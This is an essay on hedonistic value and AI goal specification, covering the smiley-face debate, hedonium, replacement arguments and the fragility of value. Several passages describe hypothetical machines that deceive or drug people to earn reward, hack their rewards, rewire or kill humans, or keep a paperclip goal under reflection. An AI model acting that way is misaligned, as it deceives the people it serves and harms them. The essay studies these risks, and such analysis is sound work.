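In *Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, and that he had since replaced the 2001 design. He also said that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

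Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Two draft papers* that telling two things apart is easy but is not the same as classifying them as people would. Suppose the training pictures show three human smiles, labelled "yes", and some dogs, cats and boats, labelled "no". The rules "a smiling human face" and "anything with the shape of a smile" both fit all these labels. They disagree only about things not in the pictures, such as a molecular smiley.

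*Magical Categories* illustrates the number of possible rules with black-and-white pictures measuring 256 by 256 pixels. Each picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule classifies every picture as a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, but any realistic amount of training barely reduces their number. A learner therefore needs a built-in tendency to prefer certain rules, and its designers have to hope that it prefers the one they had in mind.

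Hibbard reasonably answered that people also learn from a limited number of examples, yet they agree on most classifications. In a later message, *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them too if it were rewarded for doing so. Yudkowsky had claimed that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks. That may be true of a network trained only on those 100 photographs, but one also trained on a great deal of information about armies and weather could make a much better guess at what the researchers wanted.

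But in the 2001 design, the more intelligent machine might understand that nobody meant to include smileys and still receive reward for making them. This is because a simple machine first learns to recognise happiness, and engineers lock in what it learned before the more intelligent machine starts work. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in *Two draft papers* that nobody hands the AI its code to check, because "The AI *is* the code." This argument answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction.

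The charge better defends the design Hibbard published in 2004, in which the detector keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded when those people are happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He imagined the machine building tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and counting them as agreement. Hibbard could fairly reply that people would not accept a speaker as a person. However, the machine might get real people to agree by deceiving or drugging them, and rewarding it for agreement would not prevent that.

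Hibbard repudiated the permanent detector and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, though he was still not sure that the result would be unfriendly.

*Magical Categories* adds that the 2001 design would be unsafe even if the machine could identify smiles perfectly. A machine with smiles as its goal could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. This is still an error of measurement, since people can smile without being happy. Measuring happiness instead would correct that error but would not rule out the drug.

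### From pleasure to life satisfaction

Hibbard wanted critics to attack his newer ideas, so he listed the conditions a fair scenario should meet. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) defended them against Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4. The machine would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and would keep relearning how to do so as people changed. It would model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another's happiness.

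The other conditions concerned how to combine people's happiness scores. The machine would use a method, such as averaging, that gave it no reason merely to increase or reduce the number of people. It would give a dead person the worst possible score and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. If the worst score is −10, killing the third person in the earlier example now lowers the average from 4 to about 1.3 instead of raising it to 7. If unhappiness counts double, raising her from −2 to 0 is worth twice as much as raising the happiest person from 8 to 10. This weighting resembled the mother's attention that Hibbard had asked for in 2001.

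Powell replied that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered by drawing on psychologists' distinction between hedonic well-being, roughly pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, closer to living a full life. He wanted the machine to look for "long-term life satisfaction" rather than immediate pleasure. Powell said that it could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard insisted that most people would not recognise such a person as satisfied with life, because they associate satisfaction with activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would learn to judge satisfaction as they do.

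This answers the drug objection better than his 2003 reply did, but no hedonist could use it. If someone who feels completely satisfied doesn't count as satisfied because she has no work or friends, then how well her life is going depends on something other than her feelings. Hibbard had started with happiness and was now close to an objective-list theory, with the public deciding what goes on the list. Yudkowsky compared the new conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

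Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that his machine would get the most reward by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that other researchers had already described, and said that a new paper superseded his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008. He still considered the objection about smiley faces mistaken, but now moot.

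The error he admitted resembles the drug example much more than the mannequin one, because the modified people might be sincerely satisfied. Updating the machine's idea of satisfaction would not help if it learned from people it had already changed. Pearce's plan would also modify people, but only if they or their parents chose it, and they would still respond to good and bad news. A machine rewarded only for satisfaction would have no incentive to meet either condition.

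### Joy, growth and choice

Ben Goertzel's solution was to keep happiness as a goal but add two others. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) began with what he called Cosmic Hedonism, the aim of maximising the total happiness in the cosmos. He objected that even if someone could define happiness exactly, the best outcome by this standard might be a "universal orgasm", a single wave of joy in which mind, intelligence and everything else we know had disappeared.

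Goertzel therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This excludes bliss that never changes, but it doesn't protect people. He admitted that humans are far from maximally happy and would probably not survive in a universe run on joy and growth alone. Unhappy or unproductive minds could be painlessly destroyed and replaced with better ones. So he added choice, which includes the freedom to choose unhappiness or stagnation. In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, part of a 2009 online manifesto, he pointed out that choice, unlike joy and growth, requires individuals.

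Since nobody can maximise joy, growth and choice all at once, Goertzel proposed a weighted average of the three, and the outcome depends on the weights. For example, if uniform bliss scores 100 for joy and nothing for growth or choice, while a lively society scores 60 for joy and 50 for each of the others, equal weights favour the society by about 53 to 33. If joy has 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, bliss wins by 80 to 58. Goertzel did not say what the weights should be. He also considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts, but he disliked the result because everyone might choose to play video games alone for ever.

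He wanted to build these values into the way a machine thinks, as well as teach them to it. In Novamente, an AI system he and his colleagues were designing, the processes that create new concepts could receive rewards for concepts that contained new patterns and were pleasant to think about. He guessed that abstract principles such as joy and growth would survive better than "be nice to humans" when a machine repeatedly rewrote itself, and proposed testing this on simpler systems first. He cared more about a legacy of joy, growth and choice than about whether the human race lasted for millions of years.

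Goertzel's scheme avoids the worst result of maximising happiness alone, but it makes measurement harder because its designers would need reliable detectors for three things instead of one. He acknowledged that choice is as difficult to define as happiness.

### A genie that follows instructions exactly

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of Yudkowsky's institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), turned the individual objections into a general argument in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and ask you for a set of moral principles, which it will enforce exactly, throughout the universe and for ever. The genie is dangerous because it is powerful enough to use methods that no human would expect and because it follows the principles literally, without common sense. They think a superintelligent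 machine could have both properties.

They then consider what such a machine might do under different definitions of pleasure. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine told to maximise this gloss could add it to everything people feel, or rewire their brains so that they got the greatest possible pleasure from lying motionless on the ground. If designers defined pleasure more broadly as any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it could hold.

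People lying on the ground in ecstasy would have the pleasure the designers asked for, but a high number in a circuit might not feel like anything. A hedonist could therefore reject the tiny minds as another case of faulty measurement, like the mannequins. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that we value more than pleasure, because we dislike such worlds. A hedonist can answer that this dislike is a prejudice against unfamiliar lives, so the thought experiment will not persuade everyone that hedonism is false. It does show that anyone who gives a machine this goal should be very sure that the goal is right.

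Goals other than pleasure also go wrong in Muehlhauser and Helm's examples. A machine told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires could rewire people to want nothing except to lie still. They still thought the most promising approach was to start from what people would want under ideal conditions, for instance if they knew more. All of this assumes that designers will write the machine's final goal as an exact specification, and that nobody will be able to correct it later.

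### How developers give models values now

Developers of today's large language models start by training them to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, not by giving them a formula for happiness. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the models absorb human values from this text along with knowledge, and that nobody could have programmed these values explicitly because people are unaware of many of them. Developers then usually train the models further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that follow written principles.

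Hibbard was therefore right that machines could learn a good deal about what people value without anyone writing it down. But Yudkowsky's worry about rewards has also proved to be a practical problem. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, as a real problem in reinforcement learning. He compares it to teachers who raise exam results without improving their pupils' understanding.

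## Converting matter into pleasure

A machine that recognised pleasure perfectly would not make Yudkowsky's mannequins. But if its goal were to produce as much pleasure as possible, it might still take apart planets, and the people on them, to build something that feels better than any person can. Hedonium is the usual name for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. Some total hedonistic utilitarians think a universe full of it would be the best possible future, while critics of their theory often cite that prospect as a reason to reject it.

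### Five premises

The case for hedonium combines total hedonistic utilitarianism with two assumptions about the physical world.

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only suffering is bad in itself.
2. The value of an outcome is the sum of its pleasure minus the sum of its suffering.
3. It makes no difference who or what has the experience.
4. The matter and energy that anyone can ever reach are finite.
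5. Some arrangement of matter yields more net pleasure per unit of resources than any other.

Suppose that the resources that keep one woman alive for a day give her 10 units of pleasure, and that the same resources would produce 10,000 units if used for hedonium. Keeping her alive then means 9,990 fewer units of pleasure a day. By the first premise, her friendships and plans count only for the pleasure they bring, which the 10 units already include. By the third, she gets no priority for already existing. By the fourth, resources are limited, so what she uses is unavailable for hedonium. The same calculation applies to every other person, animal and forest, so in the best outcome, all resources go to hedonium except what its builders need for construction and repairs.

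One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting any of several premises. Objective-list theorists and desire theorists reject the first. A hedonist who cares about average pleasure rejects the second, though she may end up preferring a single ecstatic mind to a populated universe. Another hedonist might reject the third because she thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists anyway. On her view, a mind that is never built loses nothing. The fifth premise is partly an empirical guess, since nobody yet knows which kinds of matter can feel anything.

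The premises also concern only which outcome is best. An obligation to act follows when a utilitarian adds that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the American researcher Carl Shulman notes that the Sun gives out far more energy than all life on Earth uses, and that animals' nervous systems use only part of what life uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 160 billion watts, and the Sun's output is more than two million billion times that. Shulman concludes that if a civilisation colonised the galaxy and spent a significant share of its resources on hedonium, life on Earth would make a negligible difference to the total amount of pleasure and pain.

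### From the shockwave to *Superintelligence*

Pearce calls this kind of matter utilitronium. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, some writers use hedonium and utilitronium interchangeably, while others use utilitronium for whatever a utilitarian considers valuable, which might be satisfied preferences. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) describes a "utilitronium shockwave" that would begin with self-replicating spacecraft. They would travel at nearly the speed of light and convert the matter they reached into utilitronium, first in our galaxy and then in its neighbours. The accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually put the remaining matter out of reach, unless present theories of physics are wrong.

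Pearce suggests that Bentham's followers didn't notice this implication because they wrote for legislators, who cannot rearrange matter. He also argues that the implication already matters, even if the technology is thousands of years away. A classical utilitarian has no reason to care less about pleasure in the distant future, so she seems to have a duty to work towards the shockwave now. A negative utilitarian has no such duty, so Pearce thinks people may have misjudged which form of utilitarianism is the greater threat to intelligent life.

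Pearce questions whether the fear of not surviving the change should count so heavily against utilitronium, since few people complain that they lose their sense of self during an orgasm, and many wish it lasted longer. The comparison is not very persuasive, because people who enjoy briefly losing their sense of self expect to regain it. Pearce himself thinks that utilitronium could motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser" who likes the idea's simplicity.

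In his 2012 essay, Shulman introduced the word hedonium for computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a later summary by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, hedonium in Bostrom's book produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. The two definitions could favour different designs. A mind that ran slowly might produce more pleasure per joule but less per kilogram per second, so the better design would depend on whether energy or matter ran out first.

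Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom on a machine whose designers instruct it to find out what is objectively right and then do it. Bostrom supposes that the machine discovers hedonistic utilitarianism to be true. It might then turn the accessible universe into computers running pleasant experiences. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". In this scenario, the machine is not mistaken about what pleasure is and does exactly what its designers asked.

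### Do pleasure and pain cost the same?

Shulman gave the opposite of hedonium a name too. Dolorium would produce the most pain per unit of energy. If H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy, and D is the pain that dolorium yields, the balance for a colonised galaxy is roughly

net pleasure ≈ H × (energy spent on hedonium) − D × (energy spent on dolorium)

Suppose a civilisation uses 3 units of energy on hedonium, because some of its members want it, and 1 unit on dolorium, through cruelty or war. If hedonium produces 10 units of pleasure per unit of energy and dolorium produces 10 units of pain, the balance is 30 − 10 = +20. If dolorium produces 50 units of pain instead, the balance is 30 − 50 = −20. A classical utilitarian deciding how hard to work against human extinction therefore has to ask whether pleasure takes more energy to produce than pain.

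Shulman's default assumption is that H and D are equal, because a mind needs much the same machinery to notice, remember and act on pleasure as it does for pain. In humans, the pain of a deadly injury may well exceed the pleasure of an orgasm, but he thinks evolution explains the difference. An animal loses far more offspring by dying than it can gain from one sexual act. The designers of hedonium could set pleasure as high as the hardware allowed, since they would not be trying to make an animal reproduce. If Shulman is right, the future will be good by hedonist standards as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and "even quite weak benevolence" might be enough to bring that about.

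In a comment on the essay, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states may also be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Stimulating a nerve is enough to cause terrible pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that damage to a body is local and easy to detect, whereas good fortune is harder to identify, so evolution connected pain to certain nerves more directly. An artificial mind would not have to copy this arrangement. Gwern then argued that a mind with accurate information about the world could be very happy only if the world were in a very good state, which takes a lot of work to achieve. That might apply to Pearce's blissful descendants, who still respond to good and bad news, but not to hedonium, which would not need to know anything about the world.

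Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, doubted that much of either substance would be made, because when groups compete for resources, those that spend them on reproducing will outgrow those that spend them on bliss. If hedonists did become powerful, rivals could threaten to make dolorium unless the hedonists gave up resources, so the amounts of hedonium and dolorium might rise together. In reply, Shulman asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

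The Swedish philosopher Knutsson (2017) raises a more basic difficulty. Nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what one unit of each was, and he thinks that units of pleasure and pain are just as obscure. A unit could be defined as the smallest difference that a person can notice. Experimenters might measure this in people with mild pains, but it is hard to apply to a fish, let alone to hardware that nobody has designed. A machine could also register an enormous number of tiny differences without seeming to suffer much. Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of making the hardware, which might be lower for dolorium even if the two ran equally efficiently.

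On some theories of pleasure, pain has no equal opposite. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* cites Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, a perfectly contented mind already has as much pleasure as possible.

Shulman's argument is a good reason not to assume that pain will always be stronger than pleasure just because it is in people. It is much weaker evidence that H and D are equal, since nobody has built either substance or agreed on how to measure the pleasure or pain it would produce.

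### Many mild pleasures or a few intense ones

Knutsson points out that a hedonistic utilitarian would optimise for the greatest sum of pleasure. A large number of milder pleasures could add up to more than the most intense bliss possible, which the name "hedonium" suggests.

Suppose that a mind with pleasure w costs F + w² units of resources. F is the fixed cost of having a mind at all, and the square means that each increase in intensity costs more than the one before. Resources R can then support R/(F + w²) minds, and their total pleasure is

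P = R·w / (F + w²)

With 100 units of resources and a fixed cost of 4, the totals are as follows.

| Pleasure of each mind | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

(Half a mind could be one that exists for half the time.) The middle design is best, although its minds feel only half as much pleasure as the most intense ones. Making each mind more intense is worthwhile as long as an extra unit of pleasure takes fewer resources than the average unit. The extra unit takes about 2w and the average unit takes (F + w²)/w. These are equal when w = √F, which is 2 in this example.

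If engineers reduced F, the fixed amount of resources each mind needs, to 1, the best mind would have a pleasure of only 1, and total pleasure would rise to 50. As F approached zero, the best arrangement would approach a vast number of barely pleasant minds. But if a mind needed F + w resources, so that each added unit of pleasure took the same amount, the best design would always be the most intense one anyone could build. A hedonist cannot tell which of these futures she is recommending until she knows how the resources a mind needs depend on its pleasure.

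*The potatium shockwave* (Trammell 2019) models self-replicating robots that spread from planet to planet and create pleasant experiences. Trammell assumes that each further improvement to these experiences takes more effort than the last. He concludes that robots maximising total welfare would create a mix of mediocre experiences rather than fully optimise each planet, because the effort needed to make a very good planet perfect can achieve more on a planet where nothing feels anything yet.

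The result changes if the robots must maximize the total by a fixed date. Spreading further then brings diminishing returns, so they generally do better by bringing their planets closer to the optimum. The choice between mild and intense pleasure therefore depends on both how minds work and how long the universe remains usable.

Trammell's result makes hedonium somewhat less appealing. Pearce's comparison is with sexual ecstasy, which people want more of, but a galaxy of mediocre experiences is closer to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Someone who likes hedonium because she imagines the best feeling in the universe may find that her theory implies producing mediocre experiences instead.

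### Do the values of experiences simply add up?

A defender of hedonium can try to derive the sum in the second premise instead of assuming it. She starts from the plausible idea that anyone who prefers one future to another must be able to point to some difference between them. She then claims that a complete list of a future's experiences describes that future completely, so only what is on the list can matter. She concludes that a future's value is the total valence of its experiences.

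The claim about completeness is disputable, since the mathematician with the undetected error has the same experiences as one whose proof is correct. But even if the claim is true, the conclusion about totals does not follow from it.

Suppose two possible futures each contain four moments, all with a valence of 5. In the first, a woman hears a song, swims in the sea, solves a puzzle and talks to a friend. In the second, she hears the same song four times but forgets it each time, so she never gets bored. Both futures total 20. Someone who values variety for its own sake might add a point for each different kind of experience, which gives the first future 24 and the second 21. This calculation uses only the two lists of experiences, since a complete list also determines how varied they are. Someone who values variety can therefore accept the claim about completeness and still reject the simple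 sum. So can someone who cares how evenly pleasure is spread, provided that the list records who has each experience.

To rule out these views, the defender must also assume that an experience adds the same amount of value whatever other experiences exist. This assumption is very close to the conclusion she wanted to prove. It might be true, but the completeness of the list is not evidence for it.

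She could reply that the extra points count the same thing twice. Variety usually matters because a change of scene is refreshing, and the valence of the new experience already includes that refreshment. This is a useful warning, because people who imagine a varied day tend to imagine enjoying it more. But here every moment has a valence of 5 by stipulation, so someone who understands this and still prefers the first future is not counting anything twice.

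Another defence is that people who recoil from hedonium have confused pleasure with its usual signs, such as a human face or an eventful life. Some of them may have. But a critic can reply that the hedonist may have made a similar mistake, by confusing friendship and success with the pleasure that is usually a sign of them, so this defence doesn't settle who is wrong.

### People as raw material

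Many people object to hedonium mainly because of what would happen to everyone already alive. Philosophers first raised a similar objection against theories that give priority to suffering. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own theory that some evils are too bad for any good to outweigh.

The English version came three years later, in a reply to Karl Popper, who had suggested that utilitarians should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore implies that the ruler has a duty to use it, although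 most people would consider that wicked. Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, which such a ruler would presumably violate. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which can't happen if a "benevolent world-exploder" has killed everyone.

Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians could avoid this result by pointing to the happiness the weapon would destroy. But this defence fails if the ruler can replace that happiness. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a "replacement argument" against total utilitarianism, according to which a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy new people take their place. Knutsson argues that the replacement argument is at least as serious a problem for classical utilitarians as the ruler's weapon is for negative utilitarians.

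With some invented totals, the two theories recommend different killings.

| What happens | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Someone kills everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone kills everyone painlessly and creates a larger population | 200 | 100 | +100 |

A negative utilitarian prefers the second outcome because it contains no suffering, and considers the third the worst because it doubles the suffering. A classical utilitarian prefers the third because it has the highest balance of pleasure over suffering.

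Knutsson also uses a case from Pearce in which the world has become a paradise with no suffering. A negative utilitarian would have no reason to disturb it, but a classical utilitarian would have to approve of killing its inhabitants if they were replaced with beings whose total well-being was even slightly greater. Hedonium is an extreme version of this case because the gain in well-being would be enormous, and the victims' bodies might be used to produce it. A superintelligent machine with classical utilitarian values could use people as raw material or fuel, take the resources they need to live, or kill them because they might interfere.

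Human bodies would add very little to the matter available for conversion into pleasure. Eight billion people weigh roughly 500 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. For a total utilitarian, the gain from using their bodies is therefore small but not zero, and she has no reason within that calculation to forgo it.

Smart's defence also assumes that the world contains more happiness than suffering. Knutsson doubts this once animals are included. He cites two specialists who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They rated caged hens at −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which one rated at 3 and the other at −8. Two people's ratings cannot settle whether suffering outweighs happiness across all living things. But if future suffering would outweigh future happiness, a classical utilitarian would also have a reason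 to end sentient life without replacing it. Häggström mentions a machine that concludes that every sentient being, including people who believe they are happy, suffers more than it enjoys. The machine would then try to exterminate everyone, because the best possible total would be zero, with no sentient beings left.

### How utilitarians can reply

Some utilitarians accept the replacement of humanity. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that we should step down if wiser and happier beings could take our place, and he imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. Knutsson notes that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has not endorsed killing anyone to achieve this, and may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. This affects how people react to the idea, because a gradual change resembles children taking their parents' place, which nobody regards as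 murder.

A total utilitarian can object to the killing only if it causes suffering or reduces future happiness. Knutsson thinks this makes her position harder to defend than the negative utilitarian's. People often accept killing that prevents something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder, but few accept killing someone to create happier people. This describes common intuitions fairly, but a vet acts for the animal's sake, whereas Smart's ruler would also kill people who are glad to be alive. The comparison therefore doesn't help the negative utilitarian much either.

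Another reason Knutsson prefers the negative theory is that he doesn't believe anyone has positive experiences. When he examines his own best moments, he finds relief and excitement but nothing he would place above neutral. Most people would describe their lives differently, and he admits he is unsure what more he could say to them.

A more practical defence is that killing everyone would almost never produce the best result. An attempt to build a utilitarian superintelligence could fail and fill space with suffering. Other people would resist it, and a utilitarian who cooperated with them might achieve more of what she wants. Knutsson thinks a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI would plausibly be best by classical utilitarian standards.

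Knutsson finds similar defences for negative utilitarians. They can argue that killing only humans would leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them, and that even if someone destroyed all sentient life on Earth, it might evolve again. Using a superintelligent machine for this would be especially risky, because the machine might spread through space and create many more minds that suffer. Knutsson claims only that anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it might imply that we should kill everyone has to show that classical utilitarianism does better. He leaves open which theory is more likely to have that implication in practice.

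The practical defence reduces the danger that a utilitarian will act on her theory now. It is less reassuring about the future Bostrom describes, because a superintelligent machine might remove most of the obstacles. If the machine were sure that it would succeed and that nobody could resist, these practical reasons for sparing people would largely disappear.

Utilitarians can also argue that people usually achieve the best results by not calculating, so someone with a firm disposition against murder will do more good than someone who weighs each opportunity for it. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if a person with that disposition could not bring herself to do it. He adds that the best disposition for most people might not be the best for everyone. It might be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill if vast amounts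 of well-being depended on it.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, so they have little force in a choice between the two. He looked for new objections that apply only to the negative theory, but the reply argues that the classical theory faces worse versions of those as well.

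These arguments are about which kind of utilitarianism is worse. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can reject both kinds and still be a hedonist about what makes a life go well, because a theory of value does not by itself determine what people may do to one another.

### Leaving humanity a galaxy

People might not get to choose whether a superintelligent machine makes hedonium. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers whether a machine with an unrelated goal could adopt utilitarianism by itself. He was responding to the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who had argued that a superintelligence could reason about ethics as well as everything else, and would therefore realise that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and change its goal.

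Häggström replies that a machine needs some standard for comparing goals, and that the standard it has is its present goal. If a machine built to maximise paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has. It might switch under a threat, because switching would then lead to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a stronger machine promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the first machine changes its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first machine refuses.

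Häggström admits that this reasoning could fail if three disputed claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he doubts it but does not rule it out. If it were true, a superintelligent machine would act morally whatever its builders had done. So if hedonistic utilitarianism were the moral truth, the machine would turn everyone into hedonium, even if its builders had given it a different goal.

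If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but machines did not automatically follow it, people would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best for the universe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, and letting the machine convert everything else. A hundred billion galaxies would still produce pleasure, while humans, animals and their descendants could live in the preserve for billions of years. Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers this to complete conversion does not always put morality first, but he thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

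Häggström objects that pleasure in other galaxies is irrelevant to whether preserving the Milky Way is right, because the decision affects only the Milky Way. He supposes the preserve might support 10^24 sentient beings, while the same galaxy converted into hedonium might support 10^45 even happier ones. For a hedonistic utilitarian, choosing the preserve would then be worse than every crime in history combined. He compares Bostrom's argument from fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström would also prefer the preserve, and admits he might find the argument from fractions tempting if he had to decide.

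Bostrom's phrase is easier to defend as a description of a person's priorities. Someone who gave away all but a hundred-billionth of her fortune would clearly care a great deal about charity. But a total utilitarian would ask how much good the money she kept could have done, and the size of her gift doesn't affect the answer. Even if the preserve were reduced to one of the hundred billion or so stars in the galaxy, Häggström's figures would still imply a loss of about 10^34 happy beings.

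The preserve therefore needs a justification from outside total hedonistic utilitarianism. People might have a right not to be killed, hedonism might be false, or a bargain between people with different moral views might leave each with something they value.

Pearce suggests a similar compromise, with hedonium everywhere except on an island, or archipelago, of minds that live by gradients of bliss. He calls it inelegant in theory but effective in practice, because most people who refused conversion for themselves would not mind what happened to lifeless matter elsewhere. He says people would probably shrug if asked about turning a rock on the far side of the Moon into utilitronium. They may care more about a hundred billion galaxies, since someone who wants the future to contain art, friendship and discovery could use those galaxies too, and Bostrom's proposal would give 99.999999999% of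 them to hedonium.

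## The view that a good future needs more than pleasure

People who would rather fill the galaxies with art, friendship and discovery than with hedonium are usually pluralists, who think that more than one thing is good in itself. Most can agree with Pearce that agony is terrible and that many lives should be much happier. But they think that however good a future feels, it could still lack something that matters. Some of the best-known pluralists are transhumanists who expect the same technologies as the hedonists.

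### A pill for the joy of discovery

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than research that research could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that Stock might be right, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

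Stock seemed surprised. The two men agreed about how the pill might feel but disagreed about whether a scientist has any reason to want a discovery apart from the pleasure of making it.

Yudkowsky points out that a welcome result of an action need not be the only reason for it. If he gets a headache while writing a blog post, he may take ibuprofen both to stop the pain and to help him finish the post. Similarly, a scientist can enjoy a discovery and also want it for its own sake. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only result that counts, which is harder than showing that it is always the most important one. This is a fair account of what hedonists have to prove, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

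He thinks a good such as discovery has its full value only when somebody really discovers something and takes joy in it. He does not think beautiful or impressive things have value by themselves. He would not value a screensaver that produced lovely pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them.

That leaves open how much a pleasant illusion is worth. Suppose a real discovery brings 6 units of joy and the pill brings 9. If joy in an imaginary discovery counts for half as much, the pill is worth 4.5 and the real discovery is better. But a pill that brought 13 units would be worth 6.5, more than the real discovery. Yudkowsky means to refuse even a pill that is far more enjoyable than real work, and the intuition that reality matters somewhat is not enough to justify that. He must either give imaginary discoveries almost no value or deny that real and imaginary discoveries can be measured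 on one scale.

He feels the same about love. It would disturb him if people retreated into a holodeck, the simulated environment in *Star Trek*, and fell in love with characters that had no minds, even if they never found out. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is a similar, better-known example. He also cares whether people reach a good situation through their own efforts. If a powerful machine secretly arranged everyone's life, he would think humanity had done worse with its future, however much people enjoyed it.

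Yudkowsky admits that caring about things other than happiness has led moralists astray. Legislators who outlawed oral sex would have done better to ask only what people enjoyed. Pluralists therefore need a way to tell genuine goods from prejudices, and hedonists can fairly say they have less need of one.

### Why one missing ingredient might ruin the future

Complexity of value is the claim that what people value cannot be reduced to one simple quantity such as pleasure. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come in detail from human morals and from the standards people use to revise those morals. Such a future could still look unfamiliar, and if things go well, he expects it to be interesting in ways that people today could not understand. If a machine's designers get everything right except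 one essential value, he expects the result to be dull or empty.

Whether he is right depends partly on how different goods combine. Suppose we score futures from 0 to 1 on joy, consciousness, novelty, friendship and contact with reality. One future scores 0.9 on all five. Another scores 1 on four of them and 0 on novelty. If we add the scores, the second future is only slightly worse, with 4 against 4.5. If we multiply them, the first gets about 0.59 and the second gets 0. Value can be complex under either method, but it is fragile only if we multiply. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also treats value as a product of factors when he discusses how hard it would be to reach an excellent future.

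Boredom is Yudkowsky's main example. A machine without it that had a trillion moments to fill might spend the first million trying different experiences, then repeat the best one for the rest. That experience might be thrilling, and a person who had it once might think it very worthwhile, but Yudkowsky thinks repeating it for ever would destroy nearly all the future's value.

One objection is that intelligent machines will develop something like boredom anyway, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing seldom makes discoveries. But that reason to explore lasts only as long as exploring is useful. Once a machine has found the best moment, it has no more use for novelty, though a person might still want some.

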